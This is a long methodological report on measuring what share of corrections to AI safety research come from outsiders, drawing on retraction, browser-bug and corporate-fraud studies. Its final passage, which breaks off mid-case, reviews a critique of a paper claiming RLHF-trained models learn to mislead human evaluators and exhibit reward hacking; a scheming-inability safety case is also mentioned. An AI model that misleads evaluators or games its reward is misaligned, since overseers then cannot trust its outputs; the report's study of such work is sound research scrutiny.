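# Measuring what share of corrections to AI safety research come from outsiders

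## What the outsider share is and why anyone would measure it

The outsider share of a body of research is the fraction of its documented corrections that came from people without ties to the team whose work was wrong. This report covers AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from pursuing aims nobody intended, helping people do serious harm, or escaping human control. Researchers run experiments on whether models deceive their users, develop methods for reading a model's internal workings, test for dangerous abilities, and write mathematical arguments about how an artificial agent would behave. Any of this work can contain a mistake, such as a bug in the evaluation code or a gap in a proof, and measuring the outsider share helps show who tends to notice.

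### Who does the research and where it appears

The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. University groups work on the same problems, as do independent researchers and non-profits such as METR, which evaluates models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) roughly compares the output of the two largest groups. It credits universities with 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and companies with 255, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. The comparison does not give separate figures for non-profits or independent researchers.

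Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Peer-reviewed safety work therefore goes mostly to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and classified 2,182 as safety papers. The proportion rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Their definition of safety leans towards misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and a broader one would have included more papers.

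Much safety research reaches readers without first going through peer review. Researchers often post papers first on arXiv, a public preprint server. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of peer-reviewed work, lists leaving out such preprints as a limitation. Companies publish results on their research blogs. Researchers also post findings on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work, where readers can post objections directly below. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 safety papers, they had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing peer-reviewed collection.

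These outlets differ in how well they preserve a record of mistakes. arXiv keeps the earlier versions of a paper, but a blog's owner can replace a wrong number without noting what changed or why. A later investigator may have no way to detect such a silent correction.

### Why errors seldom leave a formal record

A journal editor who learns of an error can publish an erratum, a short notice correcting it, or retract the paper. Machine-learning conferences mostly lack these options. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem and proposes that conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. It reports that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach an erratum. Authors can't be forced to withdraw a paper and rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit the mistake.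 ICLR comes closest to an official channel for corrections because it lets researchers comment publicly on submissions, but few people see the comments and no independent expert checks them.

What happens instead is haphazard. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the authors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival. He said publicly that the community would not value a paper on the point, and the finding stayed on Twitter. They also give a case from the core of AI safety. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the one it scores highest. OpenAI researchers published a formula in 2020 for how far this selection shifts the model's output, measured by the KL divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ:

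KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They presented the expression as an equality, and later researchers relied on it when they studied what goes wrong if a system optimises too hard against an imperfect measure of human preference. Two groups later showed, in separate papers, that the expression is only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked how the correct value changes the earlier results.

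Their paper is advocacy, and they say that parts of it rest on anecdote and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques after publication is scarce. Their description of the rules is easier to check, and it needs some qualification. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) permits minor changes for a short time after the conference. It also reserves the right to revoke a paper's published status for a breach of its code of ethics, or its accepted status if no author turns up to present, but neither rule covers an honest mistake in a proof. ICML's papers appear in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), where fixing a mistake in the paper itself requires the volume editor's permission, according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Such a fix leaves an entry in a software version history, which few readers would think to check.

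The archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is one exception. It accepts errata, revised versions and retractions, and under the rules in *Requesting Corrections* (2025) its staff mark them on the paper's own page and keep the original available after a revision. The journal TMLR goes further. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* asks authors to list significant later changes in a section at the end of the paper and lets editors retract a paper for honest error. NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* that a long-running reproducibility challenge would become an official track, open to careful reports of failed reproductions. This gives some corrections a respectable place to be published, though NeurIPS did not announce any way of attaching a notice to the paper whose results failed to reproduce.

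Publicly reporting an error does not automatically lead to a correction. In the winter of 2025–26, an independent analysis identified at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 that cited works that do not exist. The conference's board replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated" and did not commit to correcting or retracting them. Jessica (2026) complained about this response in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog. ACL found the same fault in over 100 papers it had accepted for 2026 and rejected them before publication, so those cases would not enter a count of corrections to published work.

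### The ratio and the decisions inside it

With no central register to consult, anyone who wants the outsider share has to build the list of corrections first. The calculation after that is short:

outsider share = corrections that outsiders found ÷ all corrections in the dataset whose finder is known

A correction here means a documented finding that a specific published claim, number, proof or piece of code is wrong. The finder is whoever identified the error first. Suppose an investigator searches 100 safety papers, collects 30 corrections with known finders and attributes 18 of them to outsiders. The outsider share is then 18/30, or 60%.

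That figure depends on at least four decisions, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot recover any of them.

An investigator who includes forum posts in the search may well find more outsiders making corrections, because strangers can comment under a forum post within minutes, while a conference paper has no space for comments.

Counting only the corrections that authors accepted will tend to lower the outsider share, whether or not the disputed corrections are right. An author who reports a mistake in her own paper has already accepted the correction, but authors may deny or ignore a mistake that an outsider reports.

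The person who finds an error may not be the one who announces the correction. A reader may email the authors about a bug, and the authors may then post a fixed version under their own names. Crediting whoever made the announcement would count the outsider's finding as an insider's.

An outsider is someone who lacks certain ties to the original team, and the investigator has to decide which ties count. In the invented example, 6 of the 18 outsiders might have once written a paper with a member of the team they corrected. If the investigator counts past collaboration as a tie, the outsider share drops from 60% to 40%, even though the underlying events are the same.

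### Three quantities that resemble it

People can easily mistake "60% of corrections came from outsiders" for a claim about a different quantity. Extending the invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the 100 papers contain 200 errors, a total that no real investigator would know. The 30 corrections concern 30 different errors, and nobody has found the other 170. Readers and authors have also published 90 critiques of these papers, meaning objections of any kind, and outsiders wrote 81 of them.

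| Quantity | Calculation (all numbers invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider share | 18 of 30 corrections | 60% |
| Error rate | 200 errors in 100 papers | 2 per paper |
| Outsiders' share of critiques | 81 of 90 critiques | 90% |
| Chance that an outsider finds a given error | 18 of 200 errors | 9% |

The error rate describes how often researchers get things wrong, regardless of who notices, so a careless field and a careful one could have the same outsider share. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per published AI paper, identified by an automated checker based on a language model. If every mistake the checker flags counted as a correction, one sweep by one outside group could add more corrections to the dataset than all the human finders combined.

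Counting critiques overstates the role of outsiders because authors seldom publish objections to their own work, and because many objections identify no error. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the prediction that generative models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. Critics objected that the studies behind it unrealistically trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. The predicted collapse does follow from that assumption, so the dispute is largely about whether the assumption is reasonable. Critiques can also be wrong. One group published a refutation of a proposed defence against inputs designed to fool image classifiers, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. A count of critiques would include the refutation as an outsider correction, but the correction that can be documented is the one the group made, as insiders, to its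 own paper.

Most people probably want to know the chance that an outsider finds a given error, since it bears on how much protection outside scrutiny provides. The outsider share cannot tell them this because it covers only the errors somebody found, while the chance depends on all errors, including those nobody has noticed. In the example, outsiders found more errors than insiders did but still missed 91% of all errors. Converting one quantity to the other requires an estimate of the unfound errors, which is a separate and harder problem.

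### What the number has to do with openness

The outsider share matters in practice because people disagree about how much AI developers should release. Outsiders can check only what they have access to, so each thing a developer withholds rules out some checks. Some outsiders have only the paper, some also have the code and data, some can run the model because its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and a few see material under a private arrangement.

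If outsiders find many of the errors, secrecy deprives the field of a good deal of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of AI companies, points to groupthink and misaligned incentives inside the developers, which are reasons to expect outsiders to be useful. Schaeffer and colleagues' work is a small example of what access allows. They challenged the central claim of a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for an oral presentation, partly by running new experiments with that paper's code. Without the code, they would have had only the paper's published evidence. NeurIPS asks authors to make code, weights and settings accessible for this kind of external scrutiny, but also asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse.

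It is also plausible that insiders find nearly all the errors. The original team knows which runs failed and which data it discarded, and its colleagues can read code that nobody else will see. If so, withholding research prevents few corrections, and a developer with good internal review might reasonably judge that the risk of misuse outweighs that loss.

Neither reading follows from the percentage alone. A low share may result from secrecy, since people who never received the code could not have found the bug in it. A high share may mean only that insiders fix their mistakes silently. The total also matters, because outsiders who find 10% of 300 corrections have found more than outsiders who find 60% of 30. There are also options between publishing and withholding. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems in models before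 release, and the developers then addressed those problems. Such testers can be outsiders by affiliation and still depend on access that the public lacks.

Scrutiny may affect how much developers publish. Google DeepMind released a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for the claim that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies important gaps in that argument. It also raises the concern that publishing such criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future. If that concern is right, a run of successful outside corrections could leave outsiders with less to examine.

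Nobody appears to have published an outsider share for AI safety under any definition. Searches of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found none. Both sides of the openness dispute are therefore arguing without the number, and the closest evidence comes from other fields where researchers have counted who finds errors.

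## How other fields have counted who finds errors

Researchers have counted who finds errors, or something close to that, in retracted papers, insecure software and fraudulent companies. None of their figures can be used as an estimate for AI safety, but they show how much the answer depends on what record the finder happens to leave, and some of the methods are worth copying.

### Retraction notices

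When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a short notice, which often names whoever called for the retraction. Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, searched 42 databases and publishers' websites and found 4,449 retracted publications across all scholarly fields. They obtained the notices for 4,232 of them and recorded every "authority" each one mentioned. For 722 articles, the notice named nobody. For the other 3,510, the notice named some or all of the authors in 1,970 cases (56.1%) and an editor, the journal or the publisher in 2,088 (59.5%).

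The two percentages add up to more than 100 because a notice can name several authorities. At least 548 notices must have named both the authors and someone at the journal. More importantly for measuring an outsider share, the scheme has no separate category for outside researchers. Grieneisen and Zhang's categories cover publishers, editors, authors, lawyers, institutions and a US government office that investigates research misconduct, plus a residual "other". A scientist at another university who spotted the error and wrote to the editor would be counted under "other" if the notice mentioned her, but would not be counted at all if it credited only the editor.

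Grieneisen and Zhang took the retraction notices at face value, as they almost had to with thousands of them, so their figures also reflect journal policy. They quote one editor who held that only authors can retract a paper, and describe others who retract without consent when the authors don't respond. The same error, found by the same person, could therefore be counted as an author retraction or an editor retraction, depending on the journal.

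Many of these retractions had nothing to do with a wrong result. Among the 3,631 articles whose notices gave a reason, 47% involved publishing misconduct, mainly plagiarism and duplicate publication, while 42% involved doubtful data or interpretations. One publisher caused 49 retractions by accidentally printing an issue of one journal under another's title. A single honest mistake can also lead to many retractions. One group of physiologists discovered a contaminant in their chemical standards after publishing 15 articles, and promptly wrote to the journals. In a count of retractions, this one discovery appears as 15 errors caught by insiders.

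Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024), in *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, used a sample much better suited to measuring the share of corrections from outsiders. They started with 21,252 records in the Retraction Watch database, a catalogue of retractions, and kept clinical and translational research with problems in data collection, management or analysis. They excluded gross misconduct such as fabrication, which left 884 notices. The retracted papers' authors were among those retracting the paper in 512 cases (58%), but they had initiated the process in only 358 (40%). Another 277 notices (31%) did not state who initiated it.

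The first two figures are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of retractions that authors initiated, but its results section gives 40%. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because a single reviewer extracted the information on who took part. When two reviewers coded the reasons for each retraction, they disagreed on 281 of the 884 notices before settling the differences by discussion, so a second reviewer might well have disagreed about some of the initiators too.

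The 277 retractions with no recorded initiator affect the estimate more. Authors' share stays at 40% if they initiated none of these and rises to 72% if they initiated all of them. Excluding these cases gives 358 out of 607, or 59%, which is a fair estimate only if the excluded cases resemble the rest.

Even a complete record of who initiated each retraction would not show who found the errors. If a reader privately alerts the authors, and they request a retraction that the editor issues jointly with them, a coder would record the authors and the editor as retracting the paper and the authors as initiating the retraction, but would not record the reader. Baldridge and colleagues quote one notice stating that "the authors discovered statistical errors", which comes closer to identifying a finder, but someone else may have prompted the authors to look again. Coders can also miss errors that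 authors found, because an author may report her own error to a journal that then issues the notice in the editor's name alone. The 40% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of errors that authors found themselves.

### Security flaws in web browsers

Software security offers the closest precedent. A bug tracker, the database in which a project logs its faults, records who filed each report. Google and Mozilla run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of both programmes. Google paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190 totalling about $570,000. The programmes accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories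 and 24% of those in Firefox's.

These shares come from a payment scheme, so they leave out outsiders who reported flaws without going through it. Evidence from other projects suggests there are many such people. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) traced the reporters of 4,756 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software, the Linux kernel, the Apache web server and the PHP programming language. The US National Vulnerability Database does not record who first reported a flaw, so they assembled the names from security advisories, bug trackers and similar sources. Most reports in each of the four projects were unrelated to bounties, and most reporters came from outside the organisation behind the project.

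That last finding is about people, so it doesn't show that outsiders filed most of the reports. Around 20% of reporters filed around 80% of reports, so a few insiders could have filed more than a large number of outsiders who each found one flaw. An outsider share is a share of findings, and an investigator who counts finders instead may get the opposite answer.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) provides a newer and broader browser count. It covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from September 2008 to September 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from January 2012 to September 2022. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the Chromium reports (48%) and 1,837 of the Firefox reports (30%).

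The difference between 28% and 48% does not show that outsiders became far more important to Chrome, because the two studies counted different things. Finifter and colleagues counted bounty contributions among patched vulnerabilities that appeared in advisories. Atefi and colleagues counted all valid reports, whether or not they earned a bounty, and included flaws in development versions. Their totals also include duplicate reports of flaws already in the tracker.

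Duplicate reports make it hard to measure the share of errors outsiders find, because only the first person to identify an error counts as its finder. Excluding 3,905 duplicates, Chromium has 21,453 original reports. Outsiders filed 39% of these originals if they filed all the duplicates, and 57% if they filed none. For Firefox, the range is 12% to 38%. Because these ranges are so wide, "about half" for Chromium and "about a third" for Firefox safely describe the share of reports outsiders file, but not the share of flaws they find first.

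The outsider share can also rise because insiders report less, as happened in Chromium between 2019 and 2021. Outsiders filed 39% of the reports in 2019 and 60% in 2021. Outside reports rose by about a third, from 1,241 to 1,665, while internal reports fell by about two-fifths, from 1,908 to 1,130. If internal reports had stayed at their 2019 level, the outsider share in 2021 would have been 47%. More than half of the increase in the share therefore came from the drop in reports by Google's staff and automated tools.

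Anyone planning a similar study would benefit from studying how Atefi and colleagues identified outsiders, because the tracker's reporter field was often misleading. Google staff sometimes posted reports that outsiders had sent privately, and an automated tool called ClusterFuzz refiled many others. One former member of Chrome's security team had a project email address but reported several flaws after he left Google. Another person, apparently on the team, used a Gmail account. The researchers searched the comments on each doubtful report for phrases such as "credits to" and "originally reported by", and settled the remaining cases by hand.

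For Firefox, this work uncovered around 650 reports that looked internal but had come from outsiders, more than a third of all external Firefox reports. If the researchers had trusted the obvious fields, they would have put the outsider share at roughly 20% instead of 30%. They eventually determined the origin of 97% of the Firefox reports, a much higher rate than any study of retraction notices could achieve, but this took a lot of investigation even with a tracker.

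In the Firefox data, the outsiders' share also depends on the stage at which counting begins. The published percentages imply that outsiders filed about 35% of the reports on stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, and 25% of those on development versions. A browser project logs the faults its staff find before release, but researchers who catch an error in an unpublished draft normally just fix it, so no one can count it later.

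### Corporate fraud

There is no tracker for fraud, so finding out how each case came to light requires reconstructing its history. Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this for 216 cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009 manuscript, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). They started from 2,171 securities class actions, which are lawsuits that shareholders bring jointly, and kept the 501 that involved domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and several other kinds of case that were likely to be frivolous or irrelevant.

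Restricting the sample to large companies makes it unlikely that the list omits many frauds that came to light. Law firms had automated the process of filing a class action when a company's share price fell sharply, and large companies have enough assets and insurance to be worth suing. If a serious fraud at such a company became public, a lawsuit would almost certainly follow, whoever had exposed it. A similar fraud at a small company might attract no lawyer and never enter the data. The restriction also makes a case's chance of inclusion depend little on who found it, which a fair count of finders requires.

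The restriction does not account for frauds that nobody exposed, or that a board stopped too early for the public to hear of them. Dyck and colleagues expect that companies dealt with many more frauds internally than the data show. The findings also may not hold for small companies. Within the sample, the media's share of the cases that external detectors exposed rises from 13% to 24% when each case is weighted by its fines and settlements, so the mix of finders is different in costlier cases.

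To identify the detector, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case and looked for whoever had prompted the exposure, who was not always the person the press celebrated. In the Enron case, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had published its doubts earlier, rather than Sherron Watkins, whom many people know as the whistleblower. A research assistant and at least one of the authors coded each case independently. A year later, the authors coded all the cases again without consulting the first results. They also marked the cases they were most confident about and sent a 70-page document of evidence to colleagues who might know more.

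Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, had reason to hide their role in exposing fraud because they risk lawsuits if they are known to have spread bad news. Dyck and colleagues therefore reassigned a case to short sellers whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the fraud emerged. This raised the number of short-seller cases from 5 to 22. Their adjusted results are as follows.

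| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 external cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company management or board | 64 | Internal |
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
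| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

On this classification, external detectors exposed 152 of the 216 frauds, or 70%. But "external" here means anyone outside the management and the board, including the company's own employees. Counting employees as internal lowers the figure to 58%. Counting auditors as internal too, because the company hires them and opens its books to them, lowers it to 51%. An AI safety study would similarly have to decide whether a laboratory employee who finds an error in a project they didn't work on counts as an outsider.

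Employees and auditors were the only groups that relied mostly on private information from inside the company. Dyck and colleagues estimate that such access raised a group's chance of being the one to detect a fraud by about 15 percentage points. When they gave more weight to the costlier frauds, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because people will search public records when enough is at stake. Financial rewards also mattered. In healthcare, where employees who expose fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of what it recovers, they detected 7 of 17 cases, compared with 19 of 135 in other industries.

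The breakdown holds when restricted to the 112 external cases in which the researchers were most confident. But a 2007 working-paper version put auditors at 14% and industry regulators at 16%, so differences of a few percentage points between categories deserve little weight. The study may also undercount whistleblowing by staff, because a journalist who appears to have uncovered a fraud may have been secretly tipped off by an employee. And since the companies settled, usually without admitting wrongdoing, some of the "frauds" may have been negligence or mistakes.

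### What carries over to AI safety

| Study | Sample | Who counts as the finder | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grieneisen and Zhang | Notices for 4,232 retracted articles | Anyone named as calling for the retraction | Authors in 56.1% of notices that named anyone | Outside researchers have no category |
| Baldridge and colleagues | 884 notices about data problems | Whoever initiated the retraction | Authors in 40% | No initiator given in 31% |
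| Finifter and colleagues | Patched browser flaws in advisories, three years | Contributors to bounty programmes | 28% for Chrome, 24% for Firefox | Omits outsiders who did not use the programmes |
| Atefi and colleagues | 31,424 browser security reports | Whoever originally reported the flaw, after cleaning | Outsiders 48% for Chromium, 30% for Firefox | Includes duplicate reports |
| Dyck and colleagues | 216 alleged frauds at large companies | Whoever set the exposure in motion | External detectors 70% | Some detectors inferred; employees count as external |

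Although the browser counts are better measurements, the fraud study is a better model for AI safety, because the field as a whole has no bug tracker. Some research teams publish their code in repositories where users can report faults, and each report has a name and a date. These reports are useful for studying software bugs, but much less useful for a gap in a proof or a conclusion that the data do not support. For most corrections, an investigator would have to do what Dyck and colleagues did and piece together the history from whatever people wrote at the time.

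Their safeguards would also work well for AI safety research. An investigator can choose the list of works before looking for errors, so that papers aren't included just because their corrections were widely publicized. Two people can code each case separately, mark how sure they are, and publish the evidence so that those involved can object. This is practical for a few dozen corrections. There will be less evidence to read, though, because few safety papers attract close to 800 news articles, and more of the finders will probably remain unknown.

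The size threshold only partly carries over to AI safety. Limiting the search to prominent safety papers should reduce the number of missed corrections, since more people discuss these papers in public, but prominence also affects how many errors people find. AI safety also has no equivalent of the class action. When someone exposes a large fraud, the share price falls and lawyers sue, which leaves a public record even if the company stays quiet. But authors can ignore a mistake that someone finds in their safety paper, and nothing further has to happen.

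AI safety research also mostly lacks regulators. The SEC, industry regulators and other government agencies exposed 30 of the 152 externally detected frauds, and some of them could demand documents that the public never sees. Government testers examine some AI models before release, but no agency has the job of checking whether published safety research is correct. Because the fraud percentages include regulators and the browser percentages include people working for a bounty, neither set is a sensible default guess for AI safety.

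Retraction notices are the least promising source, because they seldom identify who found the error and some publishers issue very few. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers two publishers that are prominent in computing. IEEE had retracted 10,094 works. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", had retracted 354, all since 2020. A single incident accounted for 98.3% of those, which leaves about six other cases from nearly three decades of publishing. ACM also keeps an archive of removed works that outsiders cannot inspect. The large machine-learning conferences are closer to ACM than to IEEE, since they have no routine way of retracting a paper over an honest error.

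## Deciding what counts as a correction

Formal correction notices are too rare in AI safety to be the only corrections counted, so an investigator needs a definition that also works for forum posts, code repositories and preprints. Definitions from other fields can be too narrow for this. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* (Brewin, 2023), a review of errors in psychology, defines post-publication critique only as discussion in the journal that published the original article, which would exclude almost all critique of AI safety research.

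### A test that two coders can apply

Two coders are more likely to agree if each has to fill in the same three fields for every candidate:

- **The published claim.** The coder copies the sentence, number, equation or piece of code in question, and notes which version of the work it comes from.
- **The stated error.** Somebody must have said what is wrong with the claim. "These results look implausible" is too vague, but "the script counts refusals as correct answers" is specific enough.
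- **Public evidence.** This can be a counterexample, a line of code, a recalculation from released data, a new experiment, or a statement in which the authors admit the mistake.

If a coder can't fill in all three, the candidate is only a critique. Coders ask whether the claim would be wrong if the evidence is what the finder says it is, so they don't have to decide who is right. They don't count a finding that the finder later withdraws.

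An author's admission has to count as evidence, because authors who correct their own papers often write only a sentence or two and attach no proof. Otherwise, the test would remove many insider corrections and raise the outsider share. Requiring public evidence still excludes errors that company staff or government testers documented only in private.

Findings from automated checkers need a separate rule. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, studied PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, often anonymously. They removed 11,469 comments that software had posted, 13.3% of those they had collected. Many of these came from an account called "statcheck", which had tested thousands of papers for statistical inconsistencies and posted the results. An AI safety study could count a machine's finding as a correction only if a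 person or a formal proof checker has confirmed it.

### Strict and broad definitions

Brewin sorts errors by the research stage where they arise: citing earlier work, running the study, analysing the data and interpreting the findings. AI safety needs somewhat different categories because many of its results depend on code, and some on proofs.

| Kind of error | What it means | Strict definition | Broad definition |
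|---|---|---|---|
| Coding bug | The code does something other than what the paper describes or the authors intended | Admit | Admit |
| Wrong mathematics | A proof has a gap, or an equation is false as written | Admit | Admit |
| Flawed experimental design | The code works as intended, but the experiment cannot support the claim | Exclude | Admit |
| Overstated conclusion | The results are right, but a specific sentence goes beyond them | Exclude | Admit |
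| Failed replication | Someone follows the original method and gets a conflicting result, with no known cause | Exclude | Admit |

The strict definition covers errors that a competent reader can confirm by checking the code or the mathematics. The best-of-n formula from the first section qualifies because its mathematics is wrong. The broad definition adds errors that can be identified only by judging what counts as good research practice, and coders will disagree about these more often.

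A failed replication is the weakest of the five because nobody has yet said what went wrong. The first result may have been a fluke, or the second team may have made a mistake. If someone later traces the conflict to a bug, the coder should reclassify it as a coding bug, which meets the strict definition.

Under the broad definition, an objection to a paper's assumptions is only a critique by itself. For example, critics of the research on models trained on other models' output thought its assumptions were unrealistic. Such an objection becomes a correction for an overstated conclusion if the critic identifies a sentence in the paper that applies the result to situations where the assumption doesn't hold.

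Citation errors are best left out unless the paper's argument depends on the source it misdescribes. Brewin cites a summary of medical studies in which about 11% of quotations had major errors. At that rate, a paper with 50 quotations would have five or six major errors. If each counted as a correction, anyone patient enough to check references could dominate the dataset.

Including methodological problems can change a result several-fold. Wager and Veitch studied PubPeer comments and concluded that only 9 articles required action from a journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós re-examined that study using its categories and put the number at 31, of which 20 had methodological problems. Journals had issued 5 notices, which is a response rate of 16% if 31 articles needed one, or 56% if only 9 did.

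### Status and severity

Each correction also needs a status, which describes how the original team responded:

- **Accepted:** an author has publicly agreed that the claim is wrong, or has changed it and acknowledged why.
- **Disputed:** an author has publicly rejected the finding, or says that the supposed error was a legitimate choice.
- **Unanswered:** no author had responded in public by the date of coding.

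Coders should assign the status for each error separately, since authors may concede a bug and still defend the conclusion. Coders also shouldn't treat an author's silence as agreement. The author may not have seen the criticism, may think it too weak to deserve a reply, or may still be preparing one.

Recent findings will look unanswered simply because they are recent, so a study should give every finding the same amount of time to be answered, even though authors can reply on a forum much faster than a journal can investigate. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós report a delay of 296 days between a PubPeer comment and an erratum, and 541 days between a comment and a retraction, so two years would cover both.

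Severity is a separate matter. The scale below runs from a typographical slip to a reversed main conclusion.

| Level | Effect on the published work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Typographical slip: no reader would draw a different conclusion |
| 2 | Local error: a number, step or function is wrong, but every stated conclusion stands |
| 3 | Weakened conclusion: a main conclusion becomes smaller, narrower or less certain |
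| 4 | Unsupported conclusion: the evidence for a main conclusion no longer holds |
| 5 | Reversed conclusion: the corrected evidence points the other way |

The coder should judge the effect the finder has demonstrated, which may be smaller than the one the finder claims. It makes sense to leave level 1 out of the main figure, since authors often fix typing mistakes without telling anyone. Whether to give the higher levels extra weight should be decided when calculating the share.

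The type of notice would be an easy but poor measure of severity. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós rank notices from erratum at the bottom to retraction at the top. Yet in their data, 49.3% of the notices for articles that commenters accused of manipulating data or images were errata. For articles with methodological flaws, which may be innocent, 72% of the notices were retractions. The type of notice depends partly on what journals are willing to do and on whether a paper can be repaired.

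### Counting errors, not posts or papers

The unit of counting should be the error, because one critique can identify several errors or the same error as another critique. A workable rule is that two complaints describe the same error if a single fix would remove both. Under this rule, the two groups who separately showed that the best-of-n formula is only a bound made one correction between them. The physiologists' contaminated standards, which affected 15 articles, would also count once.

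Studies of retraction have used other units, which suit other questions. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós counted publications and kept only the most serious notice when a paper had several. Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023), in *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science*, split each retraction equally among its causes, so a paper retracted for two reasons added half a point to each. This keeps the total equal to the number of retracted papers, but in a measure of the outsider share it would give an error less weight merely because the same paper contained another one.

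Counting each error separately can inflate the outsider share. A critic who wants to persuade sceptical readers may list every fault, while authors who revise their own paper may write only that they "fixed several bugs". The critic's list might then count as five corrections and the authors' note as only one. Coders can reduce this bias by comparing the old and new versions of the code, where these are public. They can also recalculate the share with at most one correction per finder per paper, to see whether long lists are responsible for the result.

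### The critique of "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF"

Most of these rules are hard to apply to a dispute about a paper at ICLR 2025. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score highly with the reward model. If the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from convincing ones, the language model may learn to be convincing rather than correct.

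*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. The researchers trained models on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and APPS, a set of programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The paper mattered largely because the researchers said the effect arose under a "standard RLHF pipeline", whereas earlier studies had deliberately set up conditions that encouraged deception.

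The experiments used three set-ups. Two used QuALITY, one with a reward model trained specifically for the task and the other with a reward model trained on general human preferences. The third used APPS, where the reward came from running each program on the two easiest tests for the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wrote the critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which began during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They had planned to build on the original paper and started by running its code on QuALITY with the general reward model. They reproduced the original result, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, a pattern known as reward hacking. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A partly trained model that the original team had released chose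 B 88.5% of the time, which the team had not known.

This led the critics to read the code closely, and they found two problems. First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, although the model could have taken in 4,096. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% lacked enough information to determine the right answer. Second, the reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but none of the story, so it had no way to reward correctness.

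Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They had to replace the language model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not process texts that long. They also asked the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Finally, they ran a version that used the new model and instructions but left the story cut or missing as before.

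| Experiment on QuALITY, general reward model | Access to the story | Accuracy before and after RLHF | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, Llama 2 | Cut short for the language model, absent for the reward model | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Critics' fixes, Llama 3.1 | Full for both | 49% to 72% | No |
| Critics' partial fix, Llama 3.1 | As in the original | Still close to chance after RLHF | No |

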